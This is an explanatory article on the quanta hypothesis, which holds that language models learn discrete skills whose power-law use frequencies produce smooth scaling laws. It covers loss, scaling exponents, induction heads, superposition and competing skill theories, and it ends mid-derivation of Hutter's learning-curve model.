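# Quanta: the hypothesis that language models are built from indivisible skills

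## Background: loss, scaling laws and circuits

The quanta hypothesis is the conjecture that a large language model's knowledge comes in separate pieces, or "quanta", each of which the model either has or lacks. Michaud, Liu and colleagues proposed it in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling* (2023). They wanted to explain how the average error of language models can fall smoothly and predictably as developers make the models larger, even though some abilities seem to appear all at once. Both observations, and all the later attempts to find quanta inside real models, rely on a few ideas from machine learning.

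### Predicting the next token

A language model takes a stretch of text and outputs a probability for every token that could come next. A token is a word or part of a word, and a model's vocabulary typically has tens of thousands of them. People don't need to label the answers for training, because each document already contains the token that came next.

The standard measure of a language model's error is the cross-entropy loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. Suppose a model gives the correct token a probability of 0.9 at one position, 0.5 at the next and 0.01 at a third. With natural logarithms, the three losses are 0.105, 0.693 and 4.605 nats, and their average is 1.80 (logarithms to base 2 would give bits). The third prediction accounts for 85% of the total, so the average loss can be well above zero even when many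 predictions are nearly perfect. For comparison, a model that spread its probability evenly over 50,000 tokens would have a loss of 10.8 nats.

Even an ideal model could not reach zero loss, because many sentences could reasonably continue in several ways and no amount of knowledge would let the model always predict which one the writer picked. The part of the loss that comes from this uncertainty is called the irreducible loss, and it is the lowest loss any model can reach.

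A model is a very long list of numbers called parameters, or weights, which stay fixed once training ends. The network combines input text with these parameters, layer after layer, and produces intermediate numbers called activations, which differ from one input to the next. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025), a review of efforts to reverse-engineer neural networks, describes the parameters as implementing algorithms that transform the activations step by step into an output. On this view, a skill is part of the parameters, and the activations show it being used on a particular piece of text.

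The gradient of the loss is a list with one entry per parameter, and each entry is the rate at which the loss would change if that parameter changed slightly. An entry of 0.2 means that raising the parameter by 0.001 would raise the loss by about 0.0002. Each training step computes the gradient on a batch of text and moves every parameter slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. Researchers can also compute the gradient of the loss on a single token, which roughly shows which parameters matter for that prediction.

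### Scaling laws

A power law relates two quantities by a fixed exponent:

$$y = A\,x^{-\alpha}$$

Taking logarithms of both sides gives

$$\log y = \log A - \alpha \log x$$

which is the equation of a straight line with slope $-\alpha$. Hence the usual way of drawing such laws, on axes where each step multiplies the quantity by ten. A power law also has the property that doubling $x$ multiplies $y$ by the same factor, $2^{-\alpha}$, anywhere on the curve. An exponential decay is much steeper in the long run, since there each fixed *addition* to $x$ cuts $y$ by the same factor.

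The best-known laws of this kind for language models come from Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*. They trained transformers, the type of network behind most large language models, on text from web pages that Reddit users had linked to. The models ranged from 768 parameters to 1.5 billion, leaving out the tables that turn tokens into numbers, and the datasets from 22 million tokens to 23 billion. As long as nothing else held the model back, the loss followed

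$$L(N) = (N_c/N)^{0.076} \qquad\text{and}\qquad L(D) = (D_c/D)^{0.095}$$

where $N$ is the number of parameters, $D$ the number of training tokens, and $N_c$ and $D_c$ are constants. For training compute, optimally spent, the exponent was about 0.050. Such a relation between loss and the resources that go into a model is a scaling law, and the power in it is the scaling exponent.

These exponents are small. Doubling the parameters multiplies the loss by 0.95, and halving the loss would take roughly 9,000 times as many parameters, or about 1,500 times as much data. The regularity of the trends impressed people. They held over several orders of magnitude, and the shape of the network hardly affected them. A wide model with 6 layers came within 3% of the loss of a narrower one with 48. Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues (2022), in *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models*, argue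 that this predictability turned model-building from trial and error into something closer to engineering, because a developer could work out beforehand the resources needed to reach a given loss.

The numbers themselves are now mostly of historical interest, because Kaplan and colleagues fitted their laws without a floor. They knew that the curves had to flatten out before reaching zero, but saw no sign of it in their data. More recent work commonly fits

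$$L(N) = E + A\,N^{-\alpha}$$

where $E$ is the floor, so that only the excess above $E$ makes a straight line. The difference is not cosmetic. Take an invented case with a floor of 1.7 and an excess of 1.0 that shrinks with an exponent of 0.3. A tenfold larger model brings the total loss from 2.70 to 2.20, and anyone who ignored the floor would read off an exponent of 0.09. Over the next tenfold increase the same reading would give 0.05. Barkeshli, Alfarano and Gromov (2026), in *On the origin of neural scaling laws*, warn that leaving out the irreducible loss can easily make an exponent come out too low by more than a factor of two. With the floor included, the data exponent for DeepMind's Chinchilla models of 2022 is 0.28 in the original fit and 0.37 in a replication, according to Liu and Gore (2026), in *Neural Scaling Universality*.

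None of this explains why the loss should follow a power law. *What Scales in Cross-Entropy Scaling Law?* (2025) still calls the question unresolved, and the quanta hypothesis is one of several proposed answers.

### Abilities that appear suddenly

The average loss covers everything in the text, including spelling, grammar, the names of rivers and the closing brackets in computer code. Performance on any one task can behave differently. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) defines an ability as "emergent" if smaller models lack it and larger models have it, so that extrapolating from the smaller models' results would not have predicted it. As scale increases, the score on such a task stays near chance over several orders of magnitude and then climbs well above it.

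Arithmetic is the standard example. OpenAI released GPT-3 in several sizes in 2020, and every version with fewer than 6 billion parameters got three-digit additions right less than 1% of the time. Ganguli and colleagues give 8% for the version with 13 billion parameters and 80% for the one with 175 billion. The addition score rose tenfold between those two versions, although the average loss should fall by less than a fifth if we extend Kaplan's law for parameters to that size.

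Wei and colleagues collected many more cases. One is Word in Context, a test of whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. GPT-3 did no better than chance on it at any size, and its developers suspected that the network's design was the cause. Google's PaLM, which has a similar design and 540 billion parameters, later scored above chance, so greater scale was enough. The scale at which performance rises sharply also differs between families of models. On a set of arithmetic problems, the rise came at 13 billion parameters for GPT-3 but only at 68 billion for LaMDA, another Google model. Wei and colleagues therefore do not treat the threshold as a fixed property of the ability, and they expect better training data to lower it.

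However, Wei and colleagues also measured the cross-entropy loss on the correct answers for six of the emergent tasks, and found that it was already improving in small models whose scores were still near chance. Some of the suddenness may therefore come from how the tests are scored. By the end of 2023, Michaud (2023) was calling the existence of such jumps "slightly controversial" in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, a short talk with the same title as the paper.

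A model's average loss can fall smoothly even when its performance on individual tasks jumps, because each task is a tiny part of what the model does. Ganguli and colleagues compare this to the weather, where single days vary far more than the average of a season. The small size of each task doesn't explain why performance on it should jump, or why the average loss should follow a power law rather than some other smooth curve.

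### A circuit that forms in one short phase

We might find an answer by looking at what changes inside a network when it gains an ability. Researchers use the word "circuit" for a part of a network that carries out an identifiable computation, and the circuit they know best is the induction head. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) studied induction heads in 34 transformers throughout training.

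The circuit continues patterns. If the text has contained token A followed by token B, and A now comes up again, the circuit raises the probability of B. It consists of two attention heads, which are components that move information from one position in the text to another. Olsson and colleagues illustrate it with the opening paragraph of *Harry Potter*, where "Mrs" is at first always followed by "Dursley":

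1. A head in an earlier layer copies information about each token to the position after it. The position of "D", the first token of "Dursley", now carries the information that "Mrs" came just before.
2. When "Mrs" appears again, a head in a later layer searches the text for positions that carry that information, and finds "D".
3. The second head copies what it found to the output, which makes "D" more probable as the next token.

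The same steps work on sequences of random tokens that weren't in the training data, so the circuit is a small algorithm and not a stored list of common phrases. It can also make predictions worse. When "Mrs Potter" first appears, the trained model predicts "Dursley" again after "Mrs", and its loss there is higher than before the circuit formed.

Induction heads matter to the quanta hypothesis because of when they form. In models with more than one layer, they form between about 2.5 and 5 billion tokens of training, which is about 1 to 2% of the way through for the large models. Over the same period, the models become much better at using earlier text. Olsson and colleagues measured this by how much lower the loss is at the 500th token of a passage than at the 50th. The difference grows from under 0.15 nats to about 0.4 and then stays there. This change is large enough to leave a visible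 bump in the overall loss curve. Most changes are too small to do so, and Olsson and colleagues remark that the arrival of arithmetic would be microscopic on the same curve.

To test whether the circuit causes the ability or only appears at the same time, the researchers altered the models. A one-layer model normally cannot form the circuit, because the second head needs the output of the first. When they changed the design so that one layer was enough, the one-layer models gained the ability too. They also used ablation, which means switching off part of a model, for instance by replacing its output with zero or with its average value, to see what depends on it. In small models built only from attention layers, removing the induction heads took away almost all of the benefit from earlier text. For the large models, the evidence is mainly correlational, because they had no ablations and only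 about 15 snapshots of training.

The induction head is probably the clearest example we have of a skill that has a known mechanism and appears at a fairly definite point in training, although the transition takes more than two billion tokens. But it is only one circuit, and it does something extremely common in text, so we can't infer from it whether the thousands of rarer things a model learns appear in the same way.

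### Features and superposition

Other skills are hard to find partly because they generally don't have their own sets of neurons, the individual units of a network. This obstacle involves features, which *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) describes as properties of the input that a network represents in its activations, often as directions. In some early language systems, for example, subtracting the numbers for "man" from those for "king" and adding those for "woman" gives roughly the numbers for "queen", which suggests a direction for gender. Sharkey and colleagues say that no satisfying formal definition of a feature exists.

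A network uses superposition when it represents more features than its activations have dimensions. A space with $n$ dimensions has only $n$ directions at right angles to each other, but the number of directions that are *nearly* at right angles grows exponentially with $n$. Elhage and colleagues showed the effect in tiny networks that had to store five features in two dimensions. When all the features were present most of the time, the network kept the two most important and dropped the rest. When each feature was absent 90% of the time, the network stored all five, spread out like the corners of a pentagon. Features stored this way interfere, because one active feature looks like faint activity in its neighbours, but rare features are seldom active at the same time. Elhage and colleagues said they did not know how much of this carries over to real networks. If it does, a neuron may respond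 to several unrelated things, and nobody can find a model's skills by going through its neurons one at a time.

The quanta hypothesis is that a model learns a very large number of such skills, each in its own jump, and that most of them are useful on only a few tokens. Michaud and colleagues propose that the loss falls smoothly because it averages over these many small jumps, which would resolve the puzzle.

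## What a quantum is and what "indivisible" could mean

Michaud and colleagues define a quantum as an "indivisible computational module" that retrieves a fact, runs an algorithm or supplies some other basic skill. They start from what a model needs in order to predict text. To continue a conversation between two physicists, it needs to know some physics. To continue "2534 + 7261 =", it needs a method for adding numbers, because storing the answer to every possible sum would be a very inefficient use of its parameters. According to the quanta hypothesis, every such piece of knowledge or ability is either one quantum or a combination of several. (The name has nothing to do with "quantization" in the engineering sense, which means storing a model's parameters with fewer digits.)

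### The three parts of the hypothesis

The hypothesis combines three claims:

1. **Discreteness.** Predicting text breaks down into a list of quanta. A model either has a given quantum or lacks it, and its loss depends only on which ones it has.
2. **Order.** Some quanta lower the loss more than others, which gives them a natural order. A well-trained model learns them in that order, and a larger model gets further down the list, known as the quanta sequence.
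3. **Frequency.** The use frequency of a quantum is the fraction of tokens on which it improves the prediction. These frequencies follow a power law. If the exponent were 1, for instance, the thousandth quantum would help on a thousandth as many tokens as the first.

We can write what a model has learned as a row of ones and zeros, with a one for every quantum it has. With 40 quanta there are about a trillion such rows, and discreteness alone would allow each to have a different loss. The claim about order leaves just 41 rows, since a model must have the first $n$ quanta and none of the others. The loss then depends only on $n$, and the claim about frequency determines how much each further quantum lowers it. Together these claims are enough to derive a scaling law.

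Each claim could be wrong even if the others are right. Models might learn discrete skills in an order that varies from one training run to the next, or in a fixed order but with frequencies that don't follow a power law. A quantum's usefulness also depends on how much it lowers the loss each time it helps, as well as how often it helps. A quantum that lowers the loss by 2 nats on one token in 5,000 reduces the average loss four times as much as one that lowers it by 0.1 nats on one token in 1,000. The simplest version of the quanta model assumes that every quantum lowers the loss by the same amount wherever it helps, so that usefulness depends only on frequency.

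The hypothesis also assumes that larger models keep the quanta of smaller ones and add to them. Michaud and colleagues note that this may be false, and that networks could instead learn entirely different things as they scale. If a large model added numbers by a different method from a small one, it would not simply have learned more quanta from the same list.

### Where the idea came from

The word "quanta" alludes to the physicist Max Planck, who assumed in 1900 that energy comes in discrete amounts. Michaud and colleagues also compare their proposal to Marvin Minsky's *The Society of Mind*, which describes the mind as a collection of simple, mindless "agents". They hope quanta could provide a level of description between single parameters and overall performance, much as statistical physics connects the motion of molecules to the behaviour of a gas. The title of Michaud's 2025 MIT doctoral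 thesis, *Decomposing Deep Neural Network Minds into Parts*, reflects the same idea.

The more direct influence was research on abrupt changes during training, including the formation of induction heads and the interpretability researcher Neel Nanda's work on "grokking". In grokking, a small network memorises its training examples and much later, rather suddenly, starts to get new examples right. In 2022 Nanda conjectured that such phase changes are everywhere in training. The quanta hypothesis adds the claims about order and frequency, which turn this conjecture into an explanation of scaling laws.

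If the hypothesis is correct, networks would also be much easier to understand. Michaud and colleagues argue that understanding a network would come down to listing its quanta. Researchers might then translate each quantum into something like computer code, study it in that form, and eventually run the code in place of the network.

### Three readings of "indivisible"

The claim about discreteness gives "indivisible" one meaning, which is that a model learns a quantum wholly or not at all. But the definition also mentions modules and basic skills, and these suggest two other meanings. It helps to give all three a name:

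- A quantum is indivisible *in learning* if a model goes from lacking it to having it, without stopping halfway.
- It is indivisible *in function* if no smaller part of it would lower the loss alone.
- It is indivisible *in structure* if we can separate it from the rest of the model's weights, so that deleting it leaves other skills intact. Strictly speaking this is separateness, but it is what people usually mean by a module.

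Indivisibility in function can explain why learning looks abrupt. Take an invented mechanism with two parts of strengths $a$ and $b$, which affects the output only through their product $u = ab$. Suppose that training minimises $\tfrac{1}{2}(1-ab)^2$. The gradient for each part is then proportional to the strength of the other, so two weak parts give each other little reason to grow. If they start out equal, and training follows the gradient continuously, the product obeys

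$$\frac{du}{dt} = 2u(1-u)$$

$u$ follows an S-shaped curve. Starting from 0.0001, it takes 3.5 units of time to reach 0.1 and then only 2.2 more to reach 0.9. On a loss curve this looks like a plateau followed by a drop, but the mechanism passes through every strength between 0 and 1. Describing it as either learned or not learned is therefore only an approximation, which is good when the drop is short compared with all of training.

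Indivisibility in structure doesn't follow from either of the other two. A network could learn two skills in separate jumps and still store both in the same parameters, as we might expect if it uses superposition.

The three readings of "indivisible" need different evidence. Artificial tasks and the loss curves of single tokens mainly test whether skills are indivisible in learning. Whether a skill is indivisible in function depends on whether part of its mechanism is still useful without the rest. To test whether skills are indivisible in structure, researchers try to split a model's weights into components, or to remove one skill without harming the others.

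### Three hard cases

In the induction head, the later of the two attention heads is useless alone because it relies on information from the earlier one. The earlier head may be useful without the later one, because other circuits could also use information about which token came before. If so, the induction head contains a smaller useful part, and we could not delete both heads without damaging those other circuits. The induction head would then be divisible in function and in structure, although a model might still learn the complete pair in one short phase.

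We could save the hypothesis by counting the earlier head as a separate quantum that the induction head depends on. But then usefulness alone would not determine the order in which a model learns skills, since it may have to learn a less useful skill before a very useful one. Michaud and colleagues treat quanta as independent in their model but concede that a hierarchy of dependencies might make more sense.

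Addition raises a different problem, because parts of the skill are useful on their own. Suppose a model has to predict the last digit of a sum, with each digit as one token. If it has learned nothing, it gives all ten digits equal probability and its loss is 2.30 nats. If it has learned only that an even number plus an odd number is odd, it can rule out five digits, and the loss falls to 1.61. Predicting whether the answer is even therefore lowers the loss by 0.69 nats, even for a model that can't add. The tens digit has useful parts too. A model that adds the two tens digits but ignores the carry has narrowed the answer to two candidates, and learning to carry lowers the loss by about another 0.69 nats.

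Perhaps parity, adding a column and carrying are the quanta, and "addition" is just our name for the group. That would be a reasonable answer if the division stopped there. But if each part had useful parts of its own, and so on indefinitely, we would have a smooth process and no quanta.

How finely we divide what a model has learned into quanta can change the exponent of the power law, which describes how often quanta are used. Suppose a model has learned where Marie Curie was born, what she discovered and which prizes she won. Each fact helps predict different tokens, so by function these are separate quanta. However, they may all depend on recognising her name, and the model might store them together. Counting Curie as one quantum gives it a fairly high use frequency, while counting each fact gives several quanta with lower frequencies. Splitting every person into the same number of equally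 common facts would leave the exponent unchanged, but models presumably learn more facts about famous people than about obscure ones, so counting each fact separately would change it.

### Neurons, circuits and experts

A quantum differs from a neuron because superposition can spread one skill over many neurons. It is closer to a circuit, since a quantum that runs an algorithm would be a circuit of some kind. But researchers can call almost any working part of a network a circuit, whereas calling it a quantum also makes a claim about whether it contains smaller useful parts and how the model learned it.

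Quanta are also different from the "experts" in a mixture-of-experts model. Some layers of such a model contain several parallel sub-networks, called experts, and a small router sends each token to a few of them. Engineers choose the number and size of the experts before training, whereas the number of quanta would depend on the text and on how much the model learned. One quantum could also extend over many layers. There would be far more quanta than experts, so each expert would have to contain parts of many quanta.

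### Two other theories of skills

Arora and Goyal (2023), in *A Theory for Emergence of Complex Skills in Language Models*, take scaling laws as given and ask what they imply about skills, which is the opposite direction from the quanta model. In their framework, every short piece of text requires a random combination of several skills. Their example is a sentence by the computer scientist Terry Winograd: "The city councilmen refused the demonstrators a permit because they feared violence." To work out who "they" are, a reader has to be able to resolve pronouns, understand "because", and know that councils dislike violent demonstrations.

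Arora and Goyal define competence at a skill as the fraction of texts needing that skill on which the model answers comprehension questions correctly. They say explicitly that competence is not a matter of 0 or 1. This may still be compatible with quanta, because an all-or-nothing skill can get a fractional score. Each wrong answer counts against every skill the text requires, including any that the model applied perfectly. If a model has completely mastered pronouns but applies each of the four other required skills correctly only 90% of the time, it gets about 66% of the texts right. This scoring gives a lower bound on competence and lets Arora and Goyal avoid defining what a skill is.

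Their theory agrees with the quanta hypothesis that models tend to learn frequent skills sooner. It differs most on combinations of skills. If a tenfold increase in scale halves the excess loss, they prove that the larger model does at least as well on pairs of skills as the smaller one did on single skills. After three such increases, the same holds for groups of eight. With 10,000 skills there are around $10^{32}$ groups of eight, far more than a training text of $10^{13}$ tokens could contain, so the model must be competent at combinations it has never seen. These results are theorems, not measurements, and they depend on the random mixing of skills and on the assumption that mistakes on the questions closely track the excess loss.

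The simplest quanta model leaves out combinations of quanta because it assumes that at most one quantum matters for each token. Michaud and colleagues call such tokens monogenic, after traits like cystic fibrosis that depend on a single gene. Tokens that depend on several quanta are polygenic, as most tokens in ordinary text probably are.

*Skill-it! A Data-Driven Skills Framework for Understanding and Training Language Models* (Chen, Roberts and colleagues, 2023) defines a skill by its data, whereas Arora and Goyal leave skills undefined. A set of texts corresponds to a skill if training on some of them improves the model's predictions on the rest. This definition is easy to test, but it allows skills of any size and doesn't require them to be indivisible. Predicting the text of tax court rulings and writing questions in Spanish about a few Wikipedia articles both count as skills.

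Their experiments show skills affecting each other. In one task, a model reads a shuffled chain of statements, each of which sets a letter to 0 or 1 or makes it equal or opposite to another letter. Giving the value of the third letter in the chain is one skill. A model with 125 million parameters learned it in 35.9% fewer steps when trained on the first three letters in equal amounts than when trained only on the third. The earlier skills therefore look like prerequisites for the third. But in three-digit addition, the model also learned the ones digit in 32% fewer steps when it was trained on the tens digit as well, although the ones digit can be worked out without the tens. One possible explanation is that the two skills use some of the same parts of the network, which would count against indivisibility in structure.

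How independent the skills look also depends on how researchers group the data. Chen and colleagues drew a link between two skills wherever training on one helped with the other. Only 3.9% of the possible links were present when they grouped a set of legal texts by source, compared with 97.4% when they grouped a set of instructions by type. We can't tell from either result whether a model has separate parts for these skills. They had more success using the timing of learning. In the letter task, they grouped examples whose losses followed similar paths over ten training runs, and recovered the intended skills with 61% accuracy. Accuracy never exceeded 39% when they grouped the examples by the models' numerical representations of them.

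### Why the hypothesis is hard to refute

In a January 2026 post, *On neural scaling and the quanta hypothesis*, Michaud admits that "mechanism" and "discreteness" have no formal definition, and that he knows of no clean experiment that would falsify the hypothesis.

The hypothesis is hard to test because it can fit almost any loss curve. A token whose loss falls suddenly as models get larger may be monogenic, and one whose loss falls gradually may be polygenic, with many quanta each contributing a little. Enough small steps can match any falling curve as closely as we like. Even a sudden drop isn't decisive, since it could be due to chance in a single training run. Michaud and colleagues suggested checking this with several seeds at every model size. They also wrote in 2023 that their riskiest assumption was probably that everything a model learns is discrete, and that a smooth process might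 be a simpler explanation than a huge number of hidden steps.

*There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (Simon, Kunin and colleagues, 2026), which Michaud also co-authored, calls for such a theory to make falsifiable quantitative predictions. By that standard, the claim about frequency is the most useful part of the hypothesis, because it leads to numerical relations between measurable scaling exponents. But other theories might predict the same relations without quanta, and a mismatch could be due to the extra assumptions in the quanta model.

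Michaud's post also describes a weak version of the hypothesis, in which models learn only some skills discretely. This version is much easier to believe, and the induction head is fairly good evidence for it, but it explains less. If models learn everything else gradually, small jumps account for only part of the fall in the average loss, and we would need another explanation for why the rest follows a power law.

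## How discrete skills would add up to a smooth scaling law

Michaud and colleagues derive a scaling law from the quanta hypothesis in two steps. They first work out how the loss depends on the number of quanta a network has learned, and then how many quanta it can learn with a given number of parameters, training tokens or training steps. Both steps rely on simplifying assumptions, some of which affect only the constants in the result, while others determine the exponent.

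### From use frequencies to the loss

Let $p_k$ be the use frequency of the $k$-th quantum in the quanta sequence. The claim that use frequencies follow a power law becomes

$$p_k = \frac{k^{-(\alpha+1)}}{\zeta(\alpha+1)}$$

where $\alpha$ is a positive number. The denominator is the sum of $k^{-(\alpha+1)}$ over all whole numbers $k$, which makes the frequencies add up to 1. They should add up to 1 because the quanta model assigns exactly one quantum to each token. At $\alpha = 0.4$ the denominator is about 3.11, so the most common quantum helps on 32% of tokens and the thousandth on about one token in 49,000.

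Now suppose that tokens have an average loss of $b$ before the network learns their quantum and $a$ afterwards, and that $a$ and $b$ are the same for every quantum. A network that has learned the first $n$ quanta then has the loss

$$L_n = a\sum_{k\le n} p_k + b\sum_{k>n} p_k = a + (b-a)\sum_{k>n} p_k$$

Here $a$ is the floor, and the rest is the reducible loss. The reducible loss is $b-a$ times the fraction of tokens whose quantum the network still lacks. For large $n$ we can replace the sum by an integral:

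$$\sum_{k>n} p_k \approx \frac{1}{\zeta(\alpha+1)}\int_n^\infty k^{-(\alpha+1)}\,dk = \frac{n^{-\alpha}}{\alpha\,\zeta(\alpha+1)}$$

So the reducible loss is proportional to $n^{-\alpha}$.

We can also see this without calculus. Suppose we divide the missing quanta into groups, with ranks from $n$ to $2n$, from $2n$ to $4n$, and so on. Each group contains twice as many quanta as the one before, but each of its quanta helps on $2^{\alpha+1}$ times fewer tokens, so the whole group covers $2^\alpha$ times fewer tokens. When the network doubles its number of quanta, it learns the first group. The remaining groups have the same pattern as the original ones but are smaller by a factor of $2^\alpha$, and shrinking by the same factor with every doubling is the defining property of a power law.

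The formula also shows why the jumps would be invisible. Learning the $n$-th quantum removes a fraction of about $\alpha/n$ of the reducible loss. At $\alpha = 0.4$ that is 4% for the tenth quantum and 0.04% for the thousandth, so the curve soon looks smooth.

The power law in the loss comes from the quanta model's assumption that the use frequencies of skills follow a power law, not from the discreteness of the skills. If use frequencies fell exponentially with rank, the reducible loss would fall exponentially with $n$, even though the network still learned its skills one at a time. The assumption is somewhat plausible, because word frequencies roughly follow a power law, but we would still need to know why skill frequencies do too.

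### Unequal gains and tokens that need several quanta

Quanta probably don't all lower the loss by the same amount. Rare tokens are harder to guess than common ones, so there is more to gain from learning to predict them. Michaud and colleagues work out a case in which each quantum predicts one particular token. Before learning the quantum, the network knows only how common the token is, which gives a loss of $-\ln p_k$. Afterwards the loss is zero. The average loss is then approximately

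$$L_n \approx n^{-\alpha}\,(A + B\ln n)$$

where $A$ and $B$ depend only on $\alpha$. The logarithm grows so slowly that the curve eventually approaches a pure power law, and Michaud and colleagues call the correction small. It can still mislead anyone who reads an exponent off the curve. At $\alpha = 0.4$, the slope around a thousand quanta corresponds to an exponent of 0.30, and around a million quanta it has only risen to 0.34.

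The correction disappears in another of their cases, where learning any quantum multiplies the probability of the right token by the same factor. Rare tokens still have a higher loss than common ones, but each quantum now lowers the loss by the same amount on the tokens that depend on it, which is all the derivation requires.

The power law can hold even if a token depends on several quanta. If each quantum lowers the token's loss by a fixed amount, whatever else the network has learned, the contributions of the missing quanta still add up to $n^{-\alpha}$. But if quanta interact, the exponent can depend on how they combine. Suppose that each token depends on two quanta, drawn independently according to their use frequencies, and that a small fraction $q$ of these draws are quanta the network lacks. If the prediction improves only when the network has both quanta, it fails on nearly $2q$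 of the tokens, which leaves the exponent unchanged. If either quantum is enough, it fails on $q^2$ of them, and the exponent doubles.

### From quanta to parameters, data and training steps

The simplest assumption is that every quantum takes up the same number of parameters, $C$. A network with $N$ parameters then has room for $n = N/C$ quanta, and its reducible loss is proportional to $N^{-\alpha}$.

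Random differences in size between quanta would not change the scaling exponent, because only the average size matters when there are many quanta. A trend in size would change the exponent. If rarer quanta were more complicated, say with a size proportional to the square root of their rank, the first $n$ quanta would need a number of parameters proportional to $n^{1.5}$, and an exponent of 0.4 would fall to 0.27. The calculation also assumes that each quantum needs its own parameters. If later quanta could reuse parts of earlier ones, they might need fewer new parameters, and the loss would fall faster.

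For data, Michaud and colleagues assume that the network learns a quantum once the training set contains some threshold number $\tau$ of tokens on which it helps. A training set of $D$ tokens contains about $Dp_k$ tokens that use quantum $k$. The rarest quantum the network can learn is therefore the one for which

$$D\,p_n = \tau, \qquad\text{so}\qquad n \propto (D/\tau)^{1/(\alpha+1)}$$

The reducible loss is then proportional to $D^{-\alpha/(\alpha+1)}$. This exponent is smaller than the one for parameters because each new quantum is rarer than the last, so it takes more text to learn but uses the same number of parameters. If rarer quanta also needed more examples than common ones, the exponent would be even smaller.

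This argument assumes that the network can go over its data as often as necessary. If it sees each text only once, the limit may be the number of training steps. A quantum that helps on one token in 1,000 contributes to the gradient on only one token in 1,000, so we might expect learning time to be proportional to $1/p_k$. If the first quantum takes $T$ steps, the $n$-th takes $Tn^{\alpha+1}$, and in $S$ steps the network learns

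$$n = (S/T)^{1/(\alpha+1)}$$

quanta. The exponent is again $\alpha/(\alpha+1)$. This depends on learning time being exactly proportional to $1/p_k$, and in an artificial task built from known skills Michaud and colleagues found that it grew more slowly, as $p_k^{-0.81}$.

If we write $\alpha_N$ for the exponent for parameters and $\alpha_D$ for the one for data, we can eliminate the unknown $\alpha$:

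$$\alpha_D = \frac{\alpha_N}{1+\alpha_N}$$

Researchers can therefore test the quanta model without identifying a single quantum. But the relation between the exponents assumes that every quantum reduces the loss by the same amount. Suppose that $\alpha = 0.4$ and that the reduction from a quantum shrinks with its rank, as $k^{-0.2}$. The exponent for parameters becomes 0.6 and the one for data 0.43, whereas the formula would predict 0.375 for data. The relation is also hard to check when the exponents are small, because the two are then nearly equal. At $\alpha_N = 0.083$, for example, it gives 0.077 for data.

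Each of these calculations treats one resource as the only limit. Michaud and colleagues acknowledge that real networks can make up for a shortage of data with more parameters, and *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (Xu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) combines the two limits in a single formula.

### A worked example

The following example uses $\alpha = 0.4$ and three invented values. Each quantum lowers the loss by 2 nats where it helps, takes up 1,000 parameters and needs 100 examples to be learned.

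| Quanta learned | Tokens whose quantum is missing | Reducible loss | Parameters needed | Training tokens needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 5.1% | 0.102 nats | 1 million | 4.9 million |
| 5,657 | 2.5% | 0.051 nats | 5.7 million | 56 million |
| 32,000 | 1.3% | 0.025 nats | 32 million | 630 million |

The reducible loss halves from each row to the next. Each halving takes about 5.7 times as many parameters ($2^{1/0.4}$) and about 11.3 times as much data ($2^{1.4/0.4}$). The invented values affect the numbers in the table but not these two factors.

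The factor for data is exactly twice the factor for parameters at any $\alpha$, because the reducible loss is proportional to $n\,p_n$, the number of quanta multiplied by the frequency of the rarest one. If $n$ rises by a factor of 5.7 while the loss halves, the rarest quantum must be 11.3 times less common, so the training text must grow by the same factor for that quantum to appear often enough.

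Loss falls far more slowly at $\alpha = 0.083$, the parameter exponent that Michaud and colleagues measured on a family of language models. Halving the reducible loss would then take about 4,200 times as many parameters or 8,500 times as much data. A network with a million quanta would lack the quantum required on 30% of tokens, compared with only 0.3% at $\alpha = 0.4$, because so much of the text would depend on skills that are each very rare.

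### Quanta that a network never learns

The derivation so far assumes that the network always learns the most frequent quanta first. If it learned them in random order from a finite list, the expected loss would fall linearly with $n$, because each new quantum would reduce the loss by the same amount on average. For the derivation to work, networks must generally learn more frequent quanta sooner, though they need not follow the order perfectly.

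Dependencies between skills could change both this order and the shape of the curve. *Learning curves theory for hierarchically compositional data with power-law distributed features* (2025) contrasts independent features with the Random Hierarchy Model, an artificial task whose data are generated by applying several levels of rules in sequence. On this task, the error follows an S-shaped curve, and the number of examples at which it falls grows exponentially with the number of levels.

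Skipping some quanta altogether does surprisingly little to the exponent. Michaud's 2026 post considers a network that can never learn every $M$-th quantum, perhaps because its design can't carry out the necessary computation. The use frequencies of the missing quanta add up to

$$\sum_{j\ge1} p_{jM} = M^{-(\alpha+1)}$$

so the floor rises by $b-a$ times this amount. If the network misses every tenth quantum and $\alpha = 0.4$, the missing quanta account for 4% of tokens. They make up a tenth of the list but less than a tenth of the use, because the network still has the nine most common quanta. With our invented 2 nats per quantum, the floor is 0.08 nats higher. The network gets through the list slightly faster, since it skips a tenth of the entries, and its loss above the new floor is still proportional to $n^{-\alpha}$.

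An architecture could therefore be unable to learn some skills at any scale while its scaling curve looked normal. Someone who fitted the curve would find the usual exponent and a floor, and might take the floor to be the irreducible loss of the text. They would discover the mistake only if a different architecture had a lower floor.

In *Olmo Hybrid*, Merrill, Li and colleagues (2026) generalise this result. They call a skill expressible if a small part of the network can perform it on every input. The network may fail to learn an inexpressible skill at all, or may approximate it with a large lookup table of common cases, which takes more parameters and examples. Merrill and colleagues assume that each skill has the same chance of being inexpressible, and prove that the expected loss closely follows a power law with the same exponents as before. If inexpressible skills only need more parameters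 and examples, the loss is higher at every finite size, but its floor stays the same. If the network can never learn them fully, the floor rises too.

The theorem was meant to explain why a model that combined attention layers with recurrent layers, which process text by updating a running state, reached the same loss as a comparable transformer with 35% fewer training tokens. The proposed explanation is that the combined model can express more skills and therefore learns more of them from the same text. But the theorem assumes that a skill's frequency doesn't affect whether the network can express it. If rarer skills were harder to express, the fraction of skills missing would grow along the quanta sequence, and the exponent could change.

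### Hutter's earlier model

The exponent $\alpha/(\alpha+1)$ for data is older than the quanta hypothesis. Hutter (2021) derived it in *Learning Curve Theory* from what he considered plausibly the simplest model that could produce such a power law. In his model, every example consists of one feature, such as a word, and a label that depends only on that feature. The learner memorises each pair it sees, so one example is enough to learn a feature perfectly, and it makes errors only on features it hasn't seen before.

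If feature $i$ has probability $\theta_i$, the chance that it was missing from all $n$ training examples and then turns up next is $\theta_i(1-\theta_i)^n$. The expected error is the sum over all features:

$$E_n = \sum_i \theta_i(1-\theta_i)^n$$

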